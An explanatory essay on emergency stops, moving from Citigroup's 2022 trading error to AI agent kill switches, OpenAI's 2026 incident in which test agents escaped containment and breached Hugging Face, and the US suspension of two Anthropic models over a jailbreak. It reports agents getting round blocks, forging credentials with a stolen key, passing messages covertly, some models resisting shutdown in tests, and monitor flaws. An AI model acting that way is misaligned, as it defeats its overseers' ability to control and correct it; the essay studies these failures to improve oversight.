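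The sales lasted just under 14 minutes, from 8:56:40 to 9:10:30, and cost an average of about $3.5 million a minute. Detection took three-quarters of that time. The team that usually watched these trades was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market fell, its staff called colleagues and read newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, and the team first raised the alarm at 9:31, in an email that nobody answered.

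The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking a different screen, then needed several attempts over three and a half minutes to cancel the order. At the average pace, Citigroup would have sold another $350 million of shares in that time. A kill switch that takes several attempts to work does not cancel orders immediately in any useful sense.

A limit on the total value of a basket of shares would have stopped the whole order before it reached the market. Citigroup had used such a limit at its New York desk since 2013 but had not extended it to London. Another check suspended trading in any share whose price moved by more than a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, with no expiry date, and never reviewed the change.

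The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. It also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them.

Within two weeks, Citigroup had restored the 5% check, cut the limit for a single share from $2 billion to $250 million and given London a basket limit of $4 billion. The new basket limit is still 69 times the size of the intended trade, so a tenfold typing error would pass it. But a much lower basket limit would often have blocked legitimate trades, because the same desk was expecting a position of more than $1 billion from a client's order that morning. The limits on individual shares therefore have to catch smaller mistakes.

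### Supervisors' findings in 2025 and 2026

According to the newest reviews, most firms now have the basic controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade checks on orders at all ten. Many ran these checks on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit.

Most of the weaknesses concerned who was responsible for the controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who owned a control, and some lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to run them. Some compliance staff understood the controls poorly, which matters because they may have to tell a trader to stop. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the regulator required two of the ten firms to give formal assurances of improvement.

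The published findings don't cover kill switches. They rest largely on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents and meetings, and Knight's self-assessment had also been favourable. A timed drill in which a firm must cancel every test order and account for what remains open would be better evidence.

The Citigroup error also prompted a wider European review in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built checks into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The non-binding briefing recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing its limits, alerts or kill switch, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change.

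ESMA also says that a trading firm remains responsible for algorithms it obtains from outside suppliers. The firm must be able to suspend or end their trading without the supplier's consent or help.

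## Stopping AI agents, from 2016 to 2026

Some AI systems can learn from attempts to stop them, unlike Knight Capital's faulty router. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied programs that learn by collecting rewards while a person sometimes interrupts them. Such a program may learn to avoid interruptions that reduce its rewards, or to seek interruptions that prevent a penalty. Under certain conditions, a standard learning method called Q-learning does neither in the long run, and another standard method needs only a small change to achieve the same result. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, shows when a robot gains by leaving its off switch alone. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6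 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for an owner who knows which case applies and will switch it off in the bad one, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain that the action is good, and shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. Nobody can reliably check what a modern AI model is certain of, and some current models have acted to prevent their own shutdown in tests, so a stop should work whether or not the agent cooperates.

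### Seven places to stop an agent

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an AI agent as a loop in which a model plans a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The loop may run on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). The shop with the faulty refund agent could step in at any of seven places. The speeds below are rough and apply only if the shop built the controls beforehand.

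| Place | What the stop halts | Speed | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | A single step, such as one refund | Under a second | The agent, which may try another way |
| Session | One run of the agent, with its sub-agents if the system tracks them | Seconds | Other sessions, and jobs already sent elsewhere |
| Tool | All use of one function, such as payments | Seconds | The agents, with their other tools |
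| Credentials | Access to every system that accepts them | Seconds to hours, since some systems accept a digital pass until it expires | Work that needs no login, and any passes the agent has copied or created |
| Account | Everything the shop runs with one supplier | Seconds to minutes | The same agent under another account |
| Model service | Every agent that depends on that model | Seconds for new steps | Scripts and payments already under way, and copies of the model elsewhere |
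| Hardware | Everything on the machines | Seconds to cut the power | Copies on other machines |

Blocking a single request is the least disruptive response, but the agent may look for a way around the block. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training needed files from the internet but had no connection. According to OpenAI, it tried to break into an internal server that might have fetched them. Repeated attempts to get around a block are therefore a good reason to stop the whole session.

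Withdrawing an agent's credentials has a wider effect, but only if the agent can't make new ones. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in storage, and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. To shut out such agents, an operator has to replace the key as well as cancel the credentials.

Some firms now sell these controls ready-made. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then block the credentials the agent needs. The company says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, though Axios cites no independent test.

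Cutting off the model stops an agent from choosing new steps, but a script the agent has already started can keep running. The cutoff also affects everyone else who uses the model, as happened when Anthropic withdrew two models under a government order in June 2026.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence. Refusing to renew the licence would eventually stop a system even if nobody could log in to it, but a one-week licence could leave it running for up to seven days. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need better protection against tampering. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to require the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip.

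Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at each place where agents can act, because a stop at one place can leave activity running at another. Several stops, like several sensors in a chemical plant, help only if they don't share a weakness. If every stop relies on the same login system, an intruder who controls that system may be able to disable them all. On 19 July the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's password store, including credentials belonging to the tool that monitored the company's security.

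Even with a full set of stops, an operator can stop only the agents it has authority over. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. Where one organisation runs every agent, it can stop them all. Where several organisations share a platform, each can stop its own agents but needs agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, no central authority can stop every agent.

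### Sub-agents and expiring permissions

Suppose the refund agent splits complaints among three sub-agents, and each starts four more. There are now 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 agents, and stopping only the original leaves 15 running. *Recursive shutdown* stops an agent, everything it started, everything those agents started, and so on.

The order of shutdown matters, as it does in a chemical plant. If the system stops the 12 lowest-level agents first, the three above them may treat their silence as a fault and start replacements. The system should first block the session from creating new agents, then stop the existing ones, and finally check each against a register of which agent started which. The agents must not be able to edit that register.

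Recursive shutdown stops an agent and all its descendants, so it misses unrelated agents that cooperate with them. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test runs exchanged messages through an internal file server. Recursively shutting down one agent would have left the others, and their messages, in place. OpenAI's responders eventually disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to communicate.

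Another safeguard is to give each agent a limited lifetime. The shop could let its agent run for ten minutes at a time and require the control system to renew the permission. If the control system fails or loses contact, a faulty agent keeps running for five more minutes on average and ten at most. At £2,000 a minute, that is an average loss of £10,000 and a maximum of £20,000. A one-minute limit would cut both figures by a factor of ten, but any interruption to renewals longer than a minute would also stop every healthy agent.

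This reverses the stock exchange's timer, since the agent stops when time runs out. The limit also has to cover the agent's credentials. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens valid for a year, far longer than any sensible limit on the agents themselves.

### Holding some steps and checking who gave the order

A stop can halt only some of an agent's actions. Suppose the refund agent changes the bank details of several business customers, and a clerk suspects fraud. The shop could hold the £4,000 of refunds bound for the new accounts, along with the emails confirming them, and let unrelated refunds continue.

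If halting all refunds for half an hour costs £1,800 and one refund in 20 depends on the suspect change, holding only the affected refunds costs about £90. The minimum probability of fraud that justifies acting then falls from 45% (1,800/4,000) to about 2% (90/4,000). To identify the affected refunds, the shop needs a record of which steps used the results of other steps. The method fails if agents pass information through a channel that the record doesn't cover, because a step that looks unrelated may rely on the same bad data.

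The system also has to check who ordered the stop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's name. A name in a chat message proves very little, so it is safer to send stop orders to the software around the model, which can verify a digital signature, than to the model itself.

Stopping should still need less proof than restarting. For the shop, a forged order to pause the whole agent for 30 minutes costs £9,000, while a forged restart lets a faulty agent lose £60,000 in the same time. It makes sense to let any clerk pause refunds, much as anyone may press a factory stop button, but to require a manager's signed approval to resume them. The case for making an agent easy to stop is weaker when the agent is a safeguard, such as a fraud monitor, because a thief would gain by stopping it.

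### Stopping someone else's agent

A website under attack by an agent controls none of the seven places. It can block connections, but otherwise it can influence the agent only through the text the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether such text can act as a kill switch.

In each trial, an agent is told to do something harmful on a test website, such as collect personal data, spread misinformation or look for security holes. The 550 prompts cover eight kinds of task, and each is phrased in one of ten ways known to get past a model's refusals. The second page the agent opens contains a message meant to make it stop. The benchmark also includes 250 harmless tasks to check whether the same message stops legitimate agents.

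The researchers compared four kinds of message:

- a direct command to stop;
- a string of characters that a computer search had tuned to make one particular model refuse;
- a legal notice citing computer-crime laws;
- AutoGuard, a hidden text that an automatic search had developed on several models, intended to lead the agent to conclude that its task is illegitimate.

Researchers tested these stop signals on GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6. Each model ran as a text-only agent, as an agent that could also see images, and as an agent told in advance to ignore stop signals on web pages. The researchers also tested a fifth model with all its safety training removed.

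Some agents refuse the task before they reach the message, so the headline score leaves them out. Suppose that, in 100 trials, 40 agents refuse at the outset, 30 stop on reading the message, ten stop partway through the harm and 20 finish the task. The raw success rate is 30%, but among the 60 agents that saw the message and had not already refused, it is

0.30 / (1 − 0.40) = 50%.

Whether an agent stopped was a matter of chance and depended heavily on the underlying model. All four messages also stopped harmless agents, and the direct command stopped legitimate agents as readily as malicious ones. Results outside the laboratory would probably be worse, because the test guaranteed that the agent read the message, while a real agent might never open the page or might discard the text containing the message.

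Because such a message also stops legitimate agents, it does the most harm on a busy site. If 1,000 agents visit and ten are malicious, a message that stops 80% of all agents stops eight malicious agents and 792 legitimate ones. A site under heavy attack might accept that for an hour, but it could hardly leave the message up permanently, and an attacker who had seen it could program an agent to remove it. This kind of message also works only if the agent complies, and a good stop should not depend on that.

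### Hugging Face, July 2026

The main dates of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, in UTC, come from the two companies' accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert at OpenAI leads responders to a test of its models' hacking abilities. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, and shuts it down. |
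| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests on a rebuilt server. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet, six minutes after midnight. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing its source. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack has affected its own data. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its internal systems. |
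| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials and link the attack to OpenAI's agents. |

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had run the entire attack. The company detected the intrusion by using AI to search its security data. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model separated unusual signals from routine ones, and connecting those signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face then closed the route the intruder had used, removed its foothold and rebuilt the affected machines.

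In a later technical account, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, or about 160 an hour. The agents were inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days of that time.

OpenAI began stopping the tests only six days after the last of those actions. Tracing the source took four days from Hugging Face's announcement and depended on luck. The alert on 19 July concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. If the agents had not broken into OpenAI's systems that day, the tracing might have taken much longer.

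OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.

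The decision on 27 June is easier to understand. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert from one is weak evidence of danger. But pausing a test is less disruptive than halting a chemical plant, so it doesn't require strong evidence.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had blocked the weakness the agents had used and removed their shared credentials. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered. They had made these fixes without understanding what the agents were doing, and the agents found another way out within a day or so. The plant that restarted after its first unexplained trip in 2017, with intruders still in its network, had made a similar mistake.

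After the alert on 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin shutting down the tests. In that time the agents read the 956 secrets, gained full control of a machine and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted only the next morning. Shutting down the models took ten days. By 23 July OpenAI believed that it had stopped all work involving the research model most responsible and closely related models, but it had overlooked another copy because it was little used. It stopped that copy on 29 July.

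### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says monitoring software will page the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems. These systems examine the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the working notes a model writes before it acts. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models.

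The new rule would require someone to justify letting the test run, whereas on 27 June someone had to justify stopping it. The effect depends on how sure "conclusively" requires the teams to be. If it means 99% sure, they must pause whenever the chance of real danger is above 1%. By the formula p > C / H, that is the right threshold when the harm a pause would avert (H) is 100 times the loss it would cause (C).

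It also depends on what counts as a false positive. The alert on 27 June was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, and responders correctly traced the scanning to an authorised test. A tired engineer might call the alert a false positive even though the agents were exceeding their permission.

If OpenAI had applied the 30-minute limit to the alert on 19 July, it would have paused the tests by 12:33, about five hours sooner and before the agents read the secrets. But 30 minutes is a long time for a system this fast. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials were posted where other agents could use them only 26 minutes after confidential data first leaked from its servers. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to arrive, so an agent could act for an hour before the deadline to pause, although staff may stop a run sooner.

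Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for an immediate pause once the time is up. OpenAI's wording, that teams are "expected to" pause, leaves more to their judgement. A missed alert could also leave the agents running, much as Citigroup's trading algorithm kept selling in 2022 while a desk failed to act on 284 alerts. OpenAI says it is building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time, but until that works, the pause depends on staff acting by the deadline.

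The deadline is useful only if the monitoring raises an alert. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its detection after studying the incident, so this is weak evidence about how the system would handle something unfamiliar. Fortune notes research showing that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company's training is meant to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

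Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how patchy monitoring can be. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of them every time and 12 some of the time. It missed the other 20 in all ten runs, so no deadline for responders would have helped with those.

### OpenAI's own pauses

A pause in training halts the development of a model, not just one misbehaving run. OpenAI used several such pauses between July and September.

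| What OpenAI paused | What it required before resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From July, research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | New security controls for each type of work | Resumed piece by piece; many runs of Astra, then its next model, were still paused on 18 August |
| From July, the research model behind most of the intrusion, and models derived from it | Approval for each use, with restricted networks and monitoring | Copies in restricted storage in late August |
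| Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on new models intended for release | Stronger defences and wider monitoring | Ended after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to test the safeguards and provide more evidence of good behaviour | Still on hold on 18 August |
| From 20 September, training and internal use of its most capable models | Security testing, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | Ended on 1 October |

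OpenAI described the first four pauses in its post of 18 August and its technical report of 26 August. The last pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it then set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and that the agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* adds that some agents with no network connection between them exchanged information through tiny differences in processor timing.

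OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before resuming. It also decided to train its most advanced models without internet access, and gave them stored copies of web pages instead. This is probably the most useful change, because an agent that escapes one barrier has fewer places to go.

These pauses were latched stops, but OpenAI wrote the conditions for ending them, judged whether it had met them and lost out while it waited. Most of the conditions were also too vague for an outsider to check. For example, OpenAI didn't say how much "more evidence" of good behaviour it needed. It could resume on 1 October without a regulator's approval, whereas a new North Sea platform can't begin work until a regulator accepts its safety case.

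OpenAI announced the restart 22 days later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to The Tribune, the company said it found no internet route in testing that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would detect but might not block in time.

Outside reviewers had found problems with the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research described a pilot review from earlier in the year. One flaw they found could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

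## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models and due process

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume its models, but in June 2026 the US government took that decision away from Anthropic by barring foreigners from two of its models. No AI law specified what reasons officials had to give, whom they had to hear or when the suspension had to end. US courts had already considered similar questions in cases involving rotten poultry, a drugged racehorse and an indicted bank president.

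### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Fable 5 was open to the public, with *classifiers* (smaller AI systems) checking each exchange and blocking requests that looked like hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

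On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ, though they may both be true. An official says the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 pm. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

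Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, the requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

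Lutnick apparently intended this wider effect. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the model could not stay available.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to privately notify a single company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. The government never published this letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

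The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because officials knew exactly who would use it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

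By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In the letter ending the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and keep Mythos 5 within approved US organisations.

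### The two sides' reasons

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited laws on technology that could help a foreign military's intelligence services, but did not say what danger the models posed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest statement of the government's case. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks called the order a reluctant last resort.

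Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had made that evaluation, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. He also said that, unlike a licence application, an is-informed letter does not need sign-off from other departments.

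Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one, because nobody knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak.

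Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, described the experiment. The researchers took code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked several models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then took several manual steps to turn the fixes into scripts that tested them. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model it tried could do the same.

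An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, so a gap in Fable 5's safeguards could matter even if the first thing it let through was harmless. thezvi proposes testing this directly by taking real software in which Mythos 5 has found an exploitable flaw that rival models miss, and seeing whether the "fix this code" technique lets Fable 5 find it too. If it does, the government's worry was sound. Running this test would have been a good use of a hearing.

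Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for such a power, based on outside assessment and protected against political favouritism.

### When the state may act before it listens

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Officials must normally tell people what they plan to do and give them a chance to respond before doing it. In an emergency they may act first, as long as a fair hearing follows.

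The classic emergency case is *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). City inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had rotted, and demanded them for destruction. The warehouse company wanted a hearing first and said the poultry would stay in the same condition for three months. The Supreme Court sided with the city because someone would have had to guard the barrels until the hearing, and the guard might have failed. The owner could also sue afterwards. The court hearing that suit would not be bound by the inspectors' opinion, and the inspectors would have to pay for the poultry if it had been sound.

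*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplied the general test. A state agency had concluded that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and the federal government stopped his benefits. He had been able to see the evidence and answer in writing, but the full hearing would come only after the payments ended. The court upheld this arrangement by weighing three things:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would reduce it;
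3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

The payments mattered to Eldridge, but he would receive all the ones he had missed if he won. Medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and a full hearing before every cut-off would have been expensive.

Judges weigh these factors without putting numbers on them, but a rough calculation shows how they combine. Suppose a mistaken suspension would cost a company $60 million, and giving it three hours to answer the evidence would lower the chance of a mistake by ten percentage points. The expected benefit of waiting is then 0.1 × $60 million = $6 million. If the danger has a 5% chance of being real and would do $20 million of harm in those three hours, the expected cost of waiting is $1 million, so officials should listen first. If it would do $1 billion of harm, the expected cost is $50 million, so they should act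 first.

Once the suspension has contained the danger, a hearing no longer exposes anyone to it and takes little more than the officials' time. An emergency is therefore a reason to delay the hearing by hours or days, but seldom a reason to skip it.

The Supreme Court made much the same point in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). After a harness race in New York, a test found a stimulant in a horse trained by John Barchi, and racing officials suspended his licence for 15 days. The court allowed them to suspend him before a full hearing because they had an expert's test result and he had been able to give his side informally. But state law set no deadline for the hearing after the suspension, and then allowed up to 30 more days for a decision, so a trainer could serve the whole 15 days before anyone had to prove the case against him. The court found this unconstitutional because the state had little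 reason to delay the hearing once the trainer was suspended.

How long a suspended party can be made to wait for a hearing and decision depends on the case. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a federal bank regulator suspended the president of a small Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days after that. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted a wait of up to 90 days. It considered how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be mistaken. The court gave the indictment significant weight because an independent body had already found probable cause.

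### Weighing the June order

Anthropic had a substantial private interest. The order halted sales of its two newest models and gave customers reason to worry that its best product might disappear overnight, though the company's other models stayed available, which reduced the loss. A court might also discount the interest because the Supreme Court has held since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, but this order also affected foreigners inside the United States and, in practice, every American user. The loss was also hard to repair, because a company can rarely recover damages from the federal government for a mistaken security order. By contrast, Eldridge could have recovered his payments, and the poultry's owner could have sued the inspectors.

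The risk of error was high. Officials relied on a report about one technique, and engineers disagreed about what it showed. Anthropic had a chance to respond in Friday's calls, much as Barchi did before his suspension, and its staff argued that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same. But they were responding to what they believed the concern was. Writing a page of reasons would have taken the government very little effort and let both sides argue about the same thing. Anthropic says that CAISI has since tested both the old and the new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If so, a technical review on 12 June might have changed the decision.

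The third factor favours the government, at least for the first evening. A working method of attack can spread around the world in hours, and nobody can recall it. Officials also had good reason not to describe a jailbreak in public, but that did not justify withholding the details from Anthropic, which needed them to fix the flaw. Neither concern explains why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use.

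The Constitution probably allowed the government to stop the models before giving Anthropic a hearing, if officials honestly believed that the danger was urgent. The government's failure to put its reasons in writing or set a date for a hearing is harder to defend. The controls lasted 18 days, far less than the 90 that the court accepted for the bank president, but he had a deadline and the protection of a grand jury's finding. Anthropic had neither, and without a deadline the suspension could have lasted six months on the same terms.

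A ruling in a separate dispute shows how important notice can be. In February and March 2026, the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from government and defence work, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In August, federal judge Rita Lin held that the administration's actions were unlawful retaliation and violated due process.

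Her decision, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), traces the official reasoning to a four-page memo. Its author feared that Anthropic could disable its software during a military operation, so in effect the Pentagon suspected a hidden kill switch. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The company could have cleared up the misunderstanding at once if anyone had asked.

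Lin accepted that urgency can justify acting first, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. But she held that a general appeal to national security is not enough, and that without a specific need for haste the government must notify the organisation, share the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing. The June order has a better claim to urgency than the Pentagon's measures did, since officials were reacting to a new report about a model anyone could use. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

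### What export-control law leaves to the courts

A company that wants to overturn a federal agency's decision usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside actions that exceed an agency's powers or lack a reasoned explanation. Anthropic won part of the Pentagon case this way. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from this review, so a judge who agreed that Lutnick had explained nothing might still be unable to strike down his order for that reason.

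Courts can hear constitutional claims even when a statute limits other kinds of review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a dismissed CIA employee could not challenge the agency's judgement under the Administrative Procedure Act, but could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. A federal appeals court went further in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). The President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a US Navy site, under a statute that barred courts from reviewing his decision. The court held that the company was still entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, although the government could keep its classified evidence secret.

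Under these rulings, Anthropic could probably have obtained better procedure, but not a judge's opinion on whether Fable 5 was dangerous, because courts defer heavily to the executive on such questions. Foreign users outside the United States generally have no constitutional due process rights, so their claim would have been even weaker.

A company can also argue that an agency acted entirely outside its legal powers, though courts seldom accept this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives some grounds for this argument. Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Regulators had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that merely potential access to technology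 is not a release. One of the provisions Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, but he applied it to foreigners from every country.

The government could reply that foreign firms can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Members would have had little reason to pass it if the law already clearly covered such access.

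According to thezvi, Anthropic would plausibly win on the merits if a judge reached them, but suing would probably end any chance of a negotiated return. Because one official could restore its main product by signing a letter, Anthropic had good reason to negotiate even if the law was on its side.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The federal grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was also sudden, but more of the procedure was public. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On 13 March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order grounding the 737 MAX and, like Lutnick, held no hearing first.

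| | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Published with the order | Not published; oral account to the company |
| Activity under way | Aircraft in the air could land | No allowance |
| Access for repairs | Flights without passengers, by special permit | Foreign engineers barred for two weeks |
| End date | None | None |
| Conditions for return | Published in draft, then final after public comment | Negotiated in private |
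| Length | 20 months | 18 days |

The FAA explained that new evidence from the Ethiopian wreckage and satellite tracking pointed to similarities between the two accidents. This brief explanation stated a suspicion rather than a proven cause, but it gave Boeing and the airlines a claim to test and dispute. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order could ask a federal appeals court to review it.

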